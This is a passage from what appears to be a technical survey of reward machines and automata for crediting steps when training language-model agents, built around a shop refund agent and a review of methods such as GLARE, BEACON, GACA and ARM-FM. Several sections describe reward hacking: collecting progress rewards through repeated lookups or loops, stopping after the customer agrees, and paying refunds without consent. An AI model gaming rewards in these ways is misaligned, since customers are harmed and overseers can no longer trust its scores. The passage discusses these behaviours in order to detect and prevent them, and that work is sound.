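A short horizon also leaves out the later effects of an action. An agent might get a quick "yes" by rushing through the details of the return, and the confused customer might later dispute the refund. The one-step reward for the "yes" is 0.25 whether the agent rushed or explained the details carefully.

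Toro Icarte and colleagues saw this problem in another form when they trained a separate policy for each move between machine states. This method learned quickly but often settled on a worse overall policy, because each separate policy tried to reach its own subgoal as fast as possible. In the back-and-forth HalfCheetah task described earlier, these policies ran past each point at full speed and completed about six laps. CRM learned to slow down for the turn and completed about nine.

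The alternative is partial credit, which lets a failed attempt keep some of its progress rewards. If an attempt that stops in u₃ keeps its 0.75, attempts that get further score higher, giving GRPO a difference to learn from. But suppose the agent chooses the right account only 70% of the time. Trying to pay earns 0.7 on average under either reward, while stopping after the confirmation earns 0.75 with partial credit and 0 under the original reward. The best policy with partial credit is therefore to get the customer's agreement and then do nothing.

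### From logged events to rewards in GLARE

*GLARE*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses automata to give language-model agents denser rewards during GRPO training. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts events from the agent's attempts and turns them into symbols. In the shop, a successful lookup by email would become *auth*.
2. It translates the events into formulas in linear temporal logic, such as "no *pay* until *yes*".
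3. It compiles the formulas into deterministic automata.
4. It runs the automata over the attempts and gives rewards according to how their states change.

Language understanding is needed only at the beginning. After that, two attempts with the same symbols get the same reward, whereas a judge model might score them differently. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed et al., 2025), which the next section discusses, also uses language models to produce reward machines.

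An automaton doesn't guarantee frequent rewards. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) points out that the usual rewards from temporal-logic automata are very sparse, and an agent may have to explore blindly for a long time before it gets one. The refund machine has the same problem. GLARE's signal is denser because it rewards progress through the automaton. According to *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026), a single automaton state can also hide the details of how an agent is meeting a specification.

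GLARE was tested on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it on a table. It beat GRPO by 12.1% in success rate, and beat conventional judge models by 8.1% with 15% of the compute. It is unclear from the abstract whether these gains are percentage points or relative increases.

Whether GLARE's gain is relative or in percentage points makes little difference to how it compares with methods without automata. Published GRPO success rates on ALFWorld include 72.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 77.6% for one with 7 billion. From the lower figure, GLARE would reach 84.9% if its gain is in percentage points, or 81.6% if it is relative. From the higher figure, it would reach 89.7% or 87.0%. Methods without automata have reported higher results than these, but GLARE's abstract gives no model size or baseline score, so this isn't a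 direct comparison.

For a team that would otherwise use a judge model to score every step, GLARE's most useful result is the saving over judge models. The saving is little evidence that a team that already logs reliable events needs temporal logic, since a script could reward the same progress.

### Deciding which attempts to compare

Most alternatives to automata keep the final score and compare attempts at points where they reach the same situation. The methods differ in how they define "the same situation."

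GRPO already makes some of these comparisons. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that when several attempts begin with the same text, GRPO treats the shared text as if it had earned the average final reward of those attempts. The proof assumes that training weights all tokens equally and updates the model once per batch.

In the previous section's group, each of the three successes had an advantage of +1.29 and each of the five failures had −0.77. Suppose four attempts open with the same sentence and three of them succeed. The advantages on that sentence add up to 3 × 1.29 − 0.77, or about 3.1. If we instead give the sentence its average reward of 0.75, subtract the group's average of 0.375 and divide by the group's standard deviation, each of the four copies gets an advantage of 0.77, and the total is again about 3.1.

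Sullivan and Koller also found that steps shared by many attempts have more influence than steps that occur once, which can hinder both exploration and the repetition of good attempts. Their correction for this improved results on reasoning tasks and made training about twice as fast.

They tested it on mathematics, however, and agents may benefit less. Two refund conversations share a beginning only until the agent words a sentence differently. Both may later reach "authenticated, order read", but GRPO's hidden comparison never groups them again.

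#### Repeated observations

GiGPO, a method from 2025, does bring attempts back together. It looks for turns at which the agent saw the same observation, such as the same page of a web shop, and compares what followed. For a turn with discounted return g in a set of matching turns, the extra advantage is

Aˢ = (g − mean of the set) / standard deviation of the set.

GiGPO adds a fixed multiple of this to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt. It doesn't need a designer to name the stages, but observations have to recur. They do so less often as agents get further into long tasks, as Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*.

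GiGPO would also wrongly match two refund attempts that have both reached the message "yes, go ahead", even if only one of them authenticated the customer. Matching on the refund machine's state as well as the message would separate them.

Results from HGPO, a related method, suggest that this could help. HGPO groups turns by how much of their recent history matches. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes figures for HGPO and GiGPO from the same software framework. On ALFWorld, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, HGPO reached 94.9% and GiGPO reached 93.3%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, they reached 78.1% and 73.2%. HGPO compares histories without an automaton, so these results don't show how much a machine's state would add.

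#### Milestones

Wang and colleagues' method, BEACON, cuts each attempt into segments that end at milestones, such as picking up an object or heating it. A program detects these from changes in the environment. An action at step t in a segment that reaches its milestone at step tₖ gets the reward

rₜ = R_ms γ^(tₖ − t),

where R_ms is a fixed milestone reward and γ is 0.95. Actions after the last milestone get 0. BEACON then compares each action's reward with the average reward per step in the attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage.

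This is close to a reward machine, because the milestone detector is a labelling function and the milestones an attempt has passed serve as its progress state. Wang and colleagues also assume that what happens after a milestone depends mostly on the state reached there rather than on the earlier history, which is the property an automaton's state should have.

On the longest ALFWorld tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 53.5% of the time with GRPO, 79.5% with GiGPO and 92.9% with BEACON. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 64.7%, 79.2% and 90.0%. BEACON's lead was also large on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments, where the smaller model reached 45.3% with BEACON and 25.8% with GiGPO. BEACON used ScienceWorld's subgoal announcements in training and the other methods did not, so some of its advantage comes from extra information.

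Wang and colleagues' diagnosis of GRPO is less convincing than their results. They found that 39–47% of attempts completed a milestone but failed the task, and they say these attempts give no learning signal. But in a group with at least one success, such failures give a negative signal. They also found that over 40% of repeated actions got positive credit in some attempts and negative credit in others. Some of this mixed credit is how GRPO learns, since the balance of positive and negative shows whether an action tends to help.

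BEACON gets a signal even from groups in which every attempt failed, because milestones earn rewards regardless of the final score. That signal favours speed. If one attempt reaches a milestone in two steps and another takes ten, nearly all the early steps of the slower attempt score below average. This is harmless in a kitchen simulation, but in the shop it would reward an agent for getting to "yes" quickly, when it might have used the extra turns to explain the refund.

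#### Mixing the two kinds of credit

GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment*, mixes GRPO's advantage for the attempt with GiGPO's advantage for the turn. It gives more weight to the turn's advantage when the agent's response was surprising, meaning the model had given its words a low probability compared with the rest of the attempt. With the default settings, a response of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the turn's advantage, and one at least twice as surprising gets all of its credit from it.

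The paper's controlled tests are more informative than its headline scores. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, whole-attempt credit alone reached 85.9% and turn-level credit alone 84.6%. An equal mixture reached 93.1%, and the varying mixture reached 96.9%. Shuffling the surprise scores within each attempt lowered the result to 88.5%. Both kinds of credit therefore seem useful, and it matters which turns get which kind.

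### How far the ALFWorld scores can be compared

The methods below all used Qwen2.5-Instruct models on ALFWorld. Scores are average success rates in per cent.

| Method | Signal if every attempt fails? | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| GiGPO | No | 86.1 to 93.3 | 90.8 to 95.6 |
| BEACON | Yes | 91.4 | 94.5 |
| GACA | Only from a penalty for invalid actions | 96.9 | 98.2 |

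The ranges for GiGPO combine results from different papers and software versions. With the smaller model, its scores vary by 7 points, more than the gap between BEACON and GACA. Wang and colleagues' average scores for GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop match, to the decimal, those that the GACA paper quotes from earlier work, so they are probably not from new runs.

GACA's own control is a better baseline for judging what detailed credit adds than the GRPO figure that most of these papers use. The control used only whole-attempt credit, but had the same training budget of 300 updates and the same rule for choosing the best checkpoint as GACA. It scored 85.9%, 13 points above the GRPO figure, which reduces GACA's gain from 24 points to 11. Even this comparison uses only one trained model per setting, and the researchers chose the checkpoint that scored highest on the same tasks they reported.

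*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) reached 96.4% with the smaller model using a different method. After an attempt ends, the method adds the outcome to the context of each earlier turn and measures how much this changes the probability of the action the model took. Actions that become more probable get a larger share of the final reward. An attempt that scores 0 has no reward to divide, so this method also provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. The paper reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with no training on the benchmark, solved 86.0% of ALFWorld tasks at its high reasoning setting. ALFWorld is now fairly easy, so small differences between high scores are weak evidence about performance on harder tasks.

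None of these experiments compares an automaton's state with repeated observations or milestones under the same conditions. So we don't know whether the automaton itself improves credit assignment, or whether any reliable record of progress would do as well.

### Letting a model estimate its own progress

Web research has few clear milestones, because a useful search may look much like a useless one. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure progress by asking how likely a frozen copy of the original model would be to produce the correct answer after each tool call. Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, plus a small constant. The value of that point in the attempt and the credit for the next call are

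V(Sₖ) = log(d₀ / dₖ) and δₖ = V(Sₖ₊₁) − V(Sₖ).

A call that halves the remaining gap gets a credit of log 2, about 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A call that adds nothing gets 0, and a misleading one gets a negative credit. The credits add up to the difference between the last value and the first, so an agent can't raise the total by making pointless calls.

This has the same form as potential-based shaping with γ = 1, except that the final value isn't reset to 0. A failed attempt that gathered good evidence therefore keeps a positive total as partial credit, and TRACE relies on the ordinary outcome score to keep training directed at correct answers. TRACE also spreads credit over several turns, because a document listed by a search may become useful only when the agent opens it. As a result, the intermediate values no longer cancel exactly.

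On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed document collection, TRACE raised Qwen3-4B from 7.2% to 35.6% and a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4% to 42.6%. These gains are measured against the same models before TRACE training, so they include the full effect of reinforcement learning, not just the effect of turn-level credit.

For refunds, the method could miss the most important step, which is authenticating the customer. Reading the order makes the correct answer, the right refund call, easier to predict, but authenticating the customer may not, because the call is the same whether or not the agent does so. An automaton can give credit for authentication because its designer decided that it matters.

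*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the agent judge its own steps. When its context fills up, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that mattered, and those turns get more weight in training. Cited turns that occur in both successful and failed attempts lose the extra weight. With Qwen3-8B, Self-Credit beat the strongest of several trained baselines, which included GRPO and GiGPO, by 8.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus, or about seven more correct answers on the 83-question test set. This result can't be compared directly with TRACE's because TRACE used different model sizes and training questions.

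### What the extra reward has to teach

Frequent rewards help only if the agent learns something it needs from them. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by changing the reward in their invisible-path task, where each wrong step sends the agent back to the start.

They compared four rewards. The first was given only for reaching the goal. The second added 0.1 each time the agent advanced along the path, which it could do reliably only by remembering the path. The third, a distractor, was given as often as the second, but for returning to squares the agent already knew. The fourth subtracted a small amount for each false step. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over ten training runs without an exploration bonus.

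| Network | Goal only | Progress | Distractor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Rewarding progress helped every network with memory and had no effect on the one without. The distractor reward made all of them perform worse. It came as often as the progress reward but was smaller, at only 0.1/128 each time, so the experiment doesn't compare equal amounts of the two rewards. It does show that frequent rewards can do harm even when they are tiny.

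The penalty is the most worrying case for a shop. It didn't change the best policy, because an agent that has learned the path never takes a false step, but an agent has to take some while learning it. Every network learned to stay on known safe squares until time ran out. A refund agent that loses a little reward for each failed account lookup could similarly learn to stop looking customers up.

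Malegaonkar and colleagues use reward machines to explain the results. As with the cookie reward described earlier, a machine with a single progress state can reproduce the goal-only reward, so that reward does not directly train the agent to remember the path. A machine for τ-bench's database score likewise needs no record of the customer's consent. Drawing the smallest machine that produces a proposed reward is an easy way to find out what the reward does not check.

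These experiments did not use transformers, so the results are better evidence about how to choose rewards than about how much a language-model agent would gain.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) reports a preliminary test on language models in which the agent had to act on a hidden count that reset to zero after every fifth increase. A simple readout from the internal activations of a frozen 3-billion-parameter model recovered the count after eight steps with 61% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. But when the researchers trained a model with rewards normalised within a group, its reward never rose over 300 rounds in any of three runs, although the best policy would have earned 0.55, compared with 0.20 for random actions. The model held some of the information it needed, but training on this reward did not lead it to use that information.

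### How dense rewards go wrong

An agent can collect rewards for progress without making any. If the shop gives a reward of 0.25 for every *read* event, the agent can read the same order ten times. Rewarding changes of state instead prevents this in the refund machine, because that machine never returns to a state it has left. In a machine with loops, an agent could repeat a loop and collect the same reward again unless the designer uses potentials, which subtract reward for every step back. Yin and colleagues warn of a similar trick in which the model cites every turn in its own summary, so its citations no longer single out any turns.

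Normalisation causes a less obvious problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes the overall scale of the differences between them. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail, but one gets 0.01 of partial credit and the rest get 0. Its advantage is about 2.6, the same as a single complete success would get among seven failures. A bonus the designer thought too small to matter can therefore control training on the hardest tasks, where real successes are rare.

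Comparing rewards across different kinds of turn is also risky. Suppose a valid refund takes ten turns, and four of them get a reward of 0.25 each while the other six get zero. If the algorithm subtracts the average of 0.1 from every turn's reward, those six turns score −0.1. One of them may be the turn where the agent asked for the customer's postcode, which it needed to authenticate her.

Several methods have adjusted their normalisation accordingly. TRACE leaves its turn-level credits unnormalised, and BEACON subtracts an average within each milestone without dividing by the standard deviation. GACA divides by the standard deviation on ALFWorld but not on WebShop. The choice of normalisation can matter as much as the source of the reward, so a team that copies only the reward from a paper may get quite different results.

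*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that GRPO-trained agents collapse when they get dense rewards for prediction. The title refers to an old puzzle in which an agent that aims to predict what it will see could do very well by sitting in a dark room. The researchers registered their predictions beforehand and made 74 training runs on ALFWorld, WebShop and a third environment, using Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They concluded that whether a signal works depends on the channel through which it enters training, not on its content. Malegaonkar and colleagues found that content made a large difference, but they held the channel fixed, so both can be right. The training runs used a quarter of the usual number of episodes, in groups of four, which may have made them more fragile than a full-sized run.

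### A credit experiment for the refund agent

The safest way to use the refund machine in training is to leave the final score unchanged and use the machine's state only to decide which turns to compare. A payment in u₃ would be compared with other actions in u₃, and the agent would get no reward just for reaching u₃. This works only if some episodes succeed. If none do, the shop can add small rewards for changes of state, preferably on tasks where it has already tried better instructions and example conversations, and remove them once episodes start to succeed.

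To find out whether the automaton is worth its cost, the shop could train the same model in four ways with the same number of episodes:

- on the final score alone
- with turns matched by the latest message
- with turns matched by the message and the machine's state
- with one-step rewards for progress through the machine

The refund machine should score all four versions on new tasks, with no partial credit. The third version has to beat the second to justify the automaton, since the second gets turn-level credit without one. The shop should also track three changes, any of which would suggest that the agent may be learning to collect the reward without serving the customer: more repeated lookups, more conversations that stop after the customer says yes, and a sharp fall in the number of turns before the agent asks for confirmation.

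## Building the automaton and connecting it to what the agent does

That experiment needs a working refund machine. Somebody has to choose the events, write the code that detects them, draft the transitions, check the result and try it on recorded conversations. Language models can now do much of this work, but the research on how well they do it comes from another field. The methods below train small networks or value tables to steer a figure around a grid or move a robot arm, rather than training language-model agents, though in some cases a language model helps build the machine. Among the systems discussed so far, GLARE is an exception because it extracts events from the attempts of language-model agents.

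### Choosing the events

The shop's written policy is a good starting point. Each condition in it needs an event that makes it true and, if it can stop being true, an event that ends it. The refund machine's five labels don't include an event that ends the customer's agreement. Suppose Mei Davis agrees to the return and then writes, "Wait, I'd rather keep the bottle." No label fits, so the machine stays in u₃ and gives a reward of 1 for a refund she no longer wants. The same happens if the agent changes the terms after she has agreed. A sixth label, *withdraw*, can cover both cases by moving the machine from u₃ back to u₂. This creates a loop, so any rewards for progress must now be based on potentials, or an agent could collect them twice.

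The designer also has to decide whether a label marks an event or a lasting condition. "The agent has just issued a refund" is true only at the step when the refund happens, while "the agent has issued a refund" stays true at every later step. If a machine that allows three refunds per episode used the second label, it would count a single refund again at each step and soon report a violation.

### Labels from tool calls and labels from conversation

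Most of the refund machine's labelling function is a short program that reads tool calls and their results. It has to check the results because a failed lookup doesn't authenticate the customer and a failed refund call doesn't issue a refund.

If the log is complete, these labels are exact, but only about what the program tests. For example, *Auth* means that somebody knew a name and postcode, but the person writing may not be the account holder.

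The labels also stay exact only while the tools stay the same. If the shop renames its lookup tool, *auth* never occurs and every conversation that reads an order ends in a violation, which somebody will notice quickly. If the shop adds a tool that pays refunds as store credit, the machine ignores those refunds, which could go unnoticed for months.

*Yes* and *withdraw* depend on what the customer wrote, so they need a judge model. Suppose the judge correctly labels 95% of real confirmations as *yes*, but also gives that label to 2% of other messages. If one customer message in twenty is a real confirmation, the judge classifies about 98% of messages correctly. But 29% of its *yes* labels are false, because other messages are much more common than confirmations.

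The shop could use a simple check in code to consult the judge only when the agent's previous message contained the item and the refund amount. If half the replies to such messages are real confirmations, the same judge's *yes* labels are right 98% of the time.

### Learning to label images

A robot's camera doesn't produce tool calls, so robotics researchers have had to get labels in other ways. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) used a small set of labelled recordings to train a neural network to recognise events. The agent then practised new tasks without access to the true reward, using the network's predicted labels to run the reward machine.

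In a grid of coloured shapes, the recordings came from random movement. After training, the agent visited three triangles in a given order in every test episode, and visited all six objects under a rule about their order in 94% of episodes. With a network trained on the same recordings to predict the reward for whole tasks, the agent never succeeded at either task. That network had few examples of completed tasks to learn from, because the recordings consisted mostly of visits to single objects.

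The other test used a simulated robot with two drawers and three boxes. No recorded episode showed the robot handling more than one box, yet the agent learned to pick up all three in order. It scored 0.61 out of 1 on a task where it had to find and lift a green box, which might be in a closed drawer.

In the robot world, the agent couldn't learn without an extra signal between events. Li and colleagues estimated how close the agent was to making each label true or false, and combined the estimates according to the condition on the next transition. "A and B" gets the lower of the two estimates, and "A or B" gets the higher. With five labels, ten estimates cover every condition. A program labelled the recordings in these experiments, so they don't show how human labelling mistakes would affect the method.

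*RM-VLM* does without a labelled training set. It asks Gemma-4-31B, an open model that can read images, one question at a time, such as whether the drawer is open. A smaller network learns to imitate the answers and supplies the labels when the agent is tested. The table compares agents trained this way with the best result from methods that used no reward machine:

| World | Accuracy of Gemma's labels | Score with reward machine | Best score without one |
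|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of shapes | 99.6% | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Robot with drawer and window | 85.7% | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.73 |
| Room seen in first person | nearly 100% | 0.56 to 0.93 | 0.18 to 0.44 |

Each range covers four tasks. The average accuracy for the robot hides large differences between labels. Gemma correctly judged whether a cube was in the drawer 99.3% of the time, but whether the window was fully open only 59% of the time. Since the window was open in 36% of the images, always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time. A team should therefore measure missed events and false alarms separately for each label.

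The worst result, 0.53, came from a task that required closing and locking both the drawer and the window. With perfect labels, the same learner scored 0.97. A different learning algorithm scored 0.92 with the imperfect labels, so the harm done by bad labels depends partly on the learning algorithm.

### How one wrong label spoils an episode

Small error rates add up over a long episode. If each of 30 events has an independent 2% chance of a wrong label, the chance of at least one error is

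1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

To bring the share of episodes with a labeling error below 5%, the error rate per event would have to be about 0.17%, or one in 600. When errors cluster, for example because the judge misreads one customer's style throughout, fewer episodes contain an error, but those episodes contain several. The refund case is easier because code produces most of its labels. If the judge reads eight customer messages and mislabels 2% of them, about 15% of episodes contain an error.

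An error can outlast the step where it occurred because the machine computes each state from the previous state and the newest labels. If the judge mistakes "yes, that's my address" for a confirmation, the machine moves from u₂ to u₃ and stays there until the agent pays or the customer withdraws. A missed *auth* is worse, since the next *read* takes the machine to "violated", from which it can't recover. A missed confirmation does no lasting harm if the agent asks again, because the customer's second "yes" puts the machine in the right state.

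The RM-VLM researchers measured the effect by flipping correct labels at random in the grid task with six objects:

| Chance of flipping each label | Episodes with a wrong machine state | Success, trusting every label | Success, allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The last column comes from agents that tracked a probability for each machine state instead of a single state. If b(u) is the current probability of state u, the new probability of u′ is proportional to

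Σᵤ b(u) × P(the machine moves from u to u′ and the labeller gives this label).

The second factor combines the labeller's known error rates with an estimate of which events are likely in each state. For example, every object in the grid has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is probably a mistake. In a worked example where reaching a red object completes the task, the method still gives a 94% probability that the agent hasn't finished, while a tracker that trusted every label would mark the task complete.

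The method needs reasonable estimates of the error rates. When the true rate was 5%, assuming 2.5% did no harm, but assuming 10% made the probabilities so vague that the agent learned nothing.

The shop can use such probabilities to decide when to check again. If the judge whose *yes* labels were right 71% of the time reports a confirmation, and a second, independent check with the same error rates agrees, the probability that the customer confirmed rises to 99%. A second check by the same model on the same message is unlikely to be independent, because the model may misread the message the same way. The agent can get new evidence by asking the customer again. For scoring after the episode, the shop can also relabel the stored transcript with a better judge and rerun the machine from the start, so that labeling mistakes made during the conversation don't carry over.

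Noisy labels also make it harder for software to learn the machine itself from experience. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) search for a short machine that fits the episodes whose labels are most certain. They repeat the search when the current machine probably can't account for a new episode. The resulting agents did about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember.

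*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* addresses noisy rewards. Its algorithm finds the smallest reward machine whose random rewards fit those the agent has received.

### Letting a language model write the machine

ARM-FM, the system by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, designs the automaton automatically from a written task description and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o drafts the states, transitions and rewards. A second model, the critic, checks the draft for missing cases, unnecessary states and rewards that an agent could exploit, and GPT-4o revises it. GPT-4o then writes one Python function per event, and a critic reviews these too. A person can replace the critic in any round.

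One of the simplest tasks is to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The generated machine has four states. It gives a reward of 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the door and 1 for the goal, and subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key before opening the door. To decide whether the agent has the key, a function checks whether the simulator lists a key as the object being carried. This label is as exact as one read from a tool call, but it requires access to the simulator's internal data.

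ARM-FM also writes an instruction for each state, such as "pick up a blue key", and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The agent chooses actions based on its observation and this embedding, whereas earlier methods often learned a separate policy for each state. Learning to pick up a blue key can therefore help the agent pick up a red one, even in a different machine. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third in the same simulated world without further training. The third task was made up of familiar subtasks.

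On three hard grid tasks, an ordinary learner with the generated machine earned close to the maximum reward. The same learner made no progress without the machine, even with a bonus for exploring. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent with the machine learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. Machines also raised success rates on most of the robot tasks. These results are averages over three training runs.

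The learners without a machine received no reward for subtasks, so the main comparisons don't show that an automaton works better than a script that gives the same intermediate rewards. In a further test on up to ten tasks at once, agents that got the machine's rewards but not the embedding of its state learned several tasks but did worse than agents that got both, which shows that the state itself was useful.

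People corrected the drafts for three of the seven sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | The machine ignored the possibility of dropping the key | Add a transition for lost progress |
| Find a key among several rooms | Rewards were too rare | Reward crossing doors or entering new rooms |
| Robot tasks | The agent grasped the object but didn't move it to the target | Rescale the rewards |

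Leaving out the dropped key is the same kind of omission as leaving out the customer who changes her mind. Open models wrote 1,000 machines for another set of tasks, and nobody corrected them. By a judge model's scores, larger models wrote correct machines more often. Some models were better at drafting the machine than at writing the labelling code.

*RM-VLM* tests drafting more strictly. When Gemma chose its own events, it wrote a machine equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts across 12 tasks. With the expert's events, it succeeded in all 120. The prompt in both tests asked for a separate small machine for each independent subtask. When Gemma had to write one large machine instead, it failed all 30 attempts at three robot tasks whose steps could come in several orders. The agents in the main experiments trained with the experts' machines, though, so nobody has tested the full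 system from written description to trained agent.

### What software can check

A reward machine is small enough for software to check completely, and the machines in Creus Castanyer and colleagues' appendix show why this is worth doing. The one for the diamond task declares states u₀ to u₃ but has a transition to u₄. It also lists rewards for stone, iron and diamond on transitions that don't exist, so a program that followed it literally would reward the agent only for wood. The agent did learn the whole sequence, so the code used in the experiment may have differed from the printed version.

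The printed machine for the robot tasks has a less obvious error. It gives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it. Letting go subtracts 0.4 and returns the machine to its first state, so each pass through this loop earns 0.2. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their rewards preserve the best policy, but their argument assumes that no loop has a positive total. They state that all their machines meet this condition. The paper doesn't report that any agent exploited the loop.

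A short program can find all of these errors:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Can the machine reach every state, and reach "completed" from every progress state? | Follow all transitions from the start, then backwards from the end |
| Does every state have exactly one transition for every possible set of labels? | List the combinations |
| Can an agent earn reward by going round in circles? | Search for a loop with a positive total |
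| Do two drafts accept the same episodes? | Run both on the same labels and look for a pair of states where only one has accepted |
| Does every episode that satisfies one formula satisfy another? | Compile both and run the same search in one direction |

The refund machine's table would fail the test for missing transitions because it covers only steps with one label or none, while its original five labels can form 32 different sets. If the software around the agent guarantees one action at a time, the checker should be configured to ignore sets with more than one label.

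Comparing two drafts requires the same care. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that machines can encode the same reward function and still differ on label sequences that the environment never produces. For example, two refund machines might differ on a step labelled both *pay* and *mispay*, even though a single refund call can't be both.

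*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the separate labelling function by putting conditions on the raw observation, such as a position between two coordinates, directly on the machine's transitions. Software can then check the conditions. For example, if one transition applies to refunds of at most $100 and another to refunds of at least $100, a solver can detect that both apply at exactly $100. In the experiments, agents using these machines matched existing reward-machine methods. For the shop, such conditions could test accounts and amounts, but not whether a message expresses consent.

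### What only people can check

The original refund machine passes every test in the table, provided at most one label occurs per step, but it still pays a customer who has changed her mind. Checking the transitions could not have revealed this error, because the machine had no label for a change of mind. Software can establish that a specification is consistent or agrees with another one, but not that it expresses what its author meant. Li and colleagues similarly note that a formal language is unambiguous once its basic terms, here the labels, have a meaning, but that the terms themselves may be ambiguous.

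Software can help the author by turning differences between machines into concrete questions. Suppose a language model drafts a machine that requires *auth*, *read* and *yes* before *pay*, in any order. The software can compare this draft with the refund machine and find a short example that only the draft accepts: *auth*, *yes*, *read*, *pay*. The shop's manager can then decide, without understanding automata, whether an agent may pay a customer who agreed before the agent had looked at the customer's order.

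The remaining check uses recorded conversations. People decide which of them contain valid refunds without seeing the machine's results, and mark where each event occurred. The sample should include extra examples of rare events such as *mispay* and *withdraw*, because a random sample may contain none. When the human and machine results differ, the shop can replay the conversation through the machine using the human labels. If the results then match, the labelling function was wrong. Otherwise, either the transitions are wrong or the machine lacks a label it needs. The shop should keep some conversations for a final test, because a machine revised until it fits every example may fit only those examples.

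### If a model can write the automaton, does it need one?

A model that can draft the refund machine evidently understands that confirmation comes before payment. It could act on that understanding directly, and the automaton might then be an unnecessary detour. The experiments above can't settle this for language-model agents, because their learners were of other kinds:

| Work | What a pretrained model contributed | What learned from the machine |
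|---|---|---|
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | The machine, labelling code and state instructions | Small networks in grids, a Minecraft-like world and robot simulations |
| *RM-VLM* | Image labels, and machines in a separate test | Small networks in grids, a 3D room and a robot simulation |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing in the training experiments | Small networks in a grid and a robot simulation |
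| Parac and colleagues | Nothing | Small networks in simulated worlds |
| Krug and Neider | Nothing | Value tables and small networks in simulated worlds |

In one of two close comparisons, Creus Castanyer and colleagues also had a language model act directly in the grid, reasoning in writing before each move. It made no progress on the three hard tasks. But moving square by square is very different from calling a shop's tools, and the experiment dates from 2025.

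*RM-VLM* compared two ways of using Gemma. When Gemma judged whether a whole task had succeeded, the resulting agent completed the three-triangle sequence in 14% of episodes. When Gemma answered small questions and a reward machine combined the answers, the agent always succeeded. This suggests that a model can judge the parts of a task reliably even when it can't reliably judge the whole. The result is weaker evidence about current agents, which read an ordered text transcript and may be much better than Gemma at judging it.

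A better reason to keep the automaton is that writing a rule and following it are different tasks. The model writes the machine once, and people can review it before using it. The agent has to follow the rule in every conversation, including long ones with customers who argue. An agent that follows the rule 99% of the time breaks it 100 times in 10,000 refunds, whereas a correct machine with exact labels gives the right verdict on every refund.

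That advantage shrinks as more of the labels come from a judge. In the refund machine, code supplies *auth*, *read*, *pay* and *mispay*, and only *yes* and *withdraw* need a judge. So the machine can be exact about authentication, order lookups and accounts, but its record of consent will be only as reliable as the model that reads the customer's messages.

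## Enforcing rules while the agent runs

Software between the agent and the shop's tools can use the refund machine to check a refund before any money is sent. When the agent proposes the call, the software can work out which label the call would produce, look up the transition, and block the call if the transition leads to "violated". This run-time enforcement works with any model, including one the shop can't train, and it acts in the same episode where the agent would have broken the rule.

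### A high average reward can hide rare violations

Training raises the agent's average reward, which a rare violation hardly changes. An agent that pays without asking in one episode out of 1,000 loses only 0.001 of its average reward. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, it can expect ten such payments. The chance of a month without any is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. GRPO would also have few chances to correct the behavior, because only about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would include it.

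The average can even favour the agent that breaks rules. Suppose a careful agent never breaks a rule but completes only 90% of refunds, because it gives up when customers are slow to confirm. A hasty agent completes 95% properly and pays without consent in another 0.5%. The refund machine gives the hasty agent an average of 0.95 and the careful one 0.90. If each violation cost c, the careful agent would come out ahead only when

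0.95 − 0.005c < 0.90,

which means c > 10. The designer would have to know both agents' habits to choose that number. The penalty of minus infinity in Alechina and Logan's slides removes the trade-off on paper, but GRPO can't compute a mean or a standard deviation from it.

### Using the same rules to reward and to block

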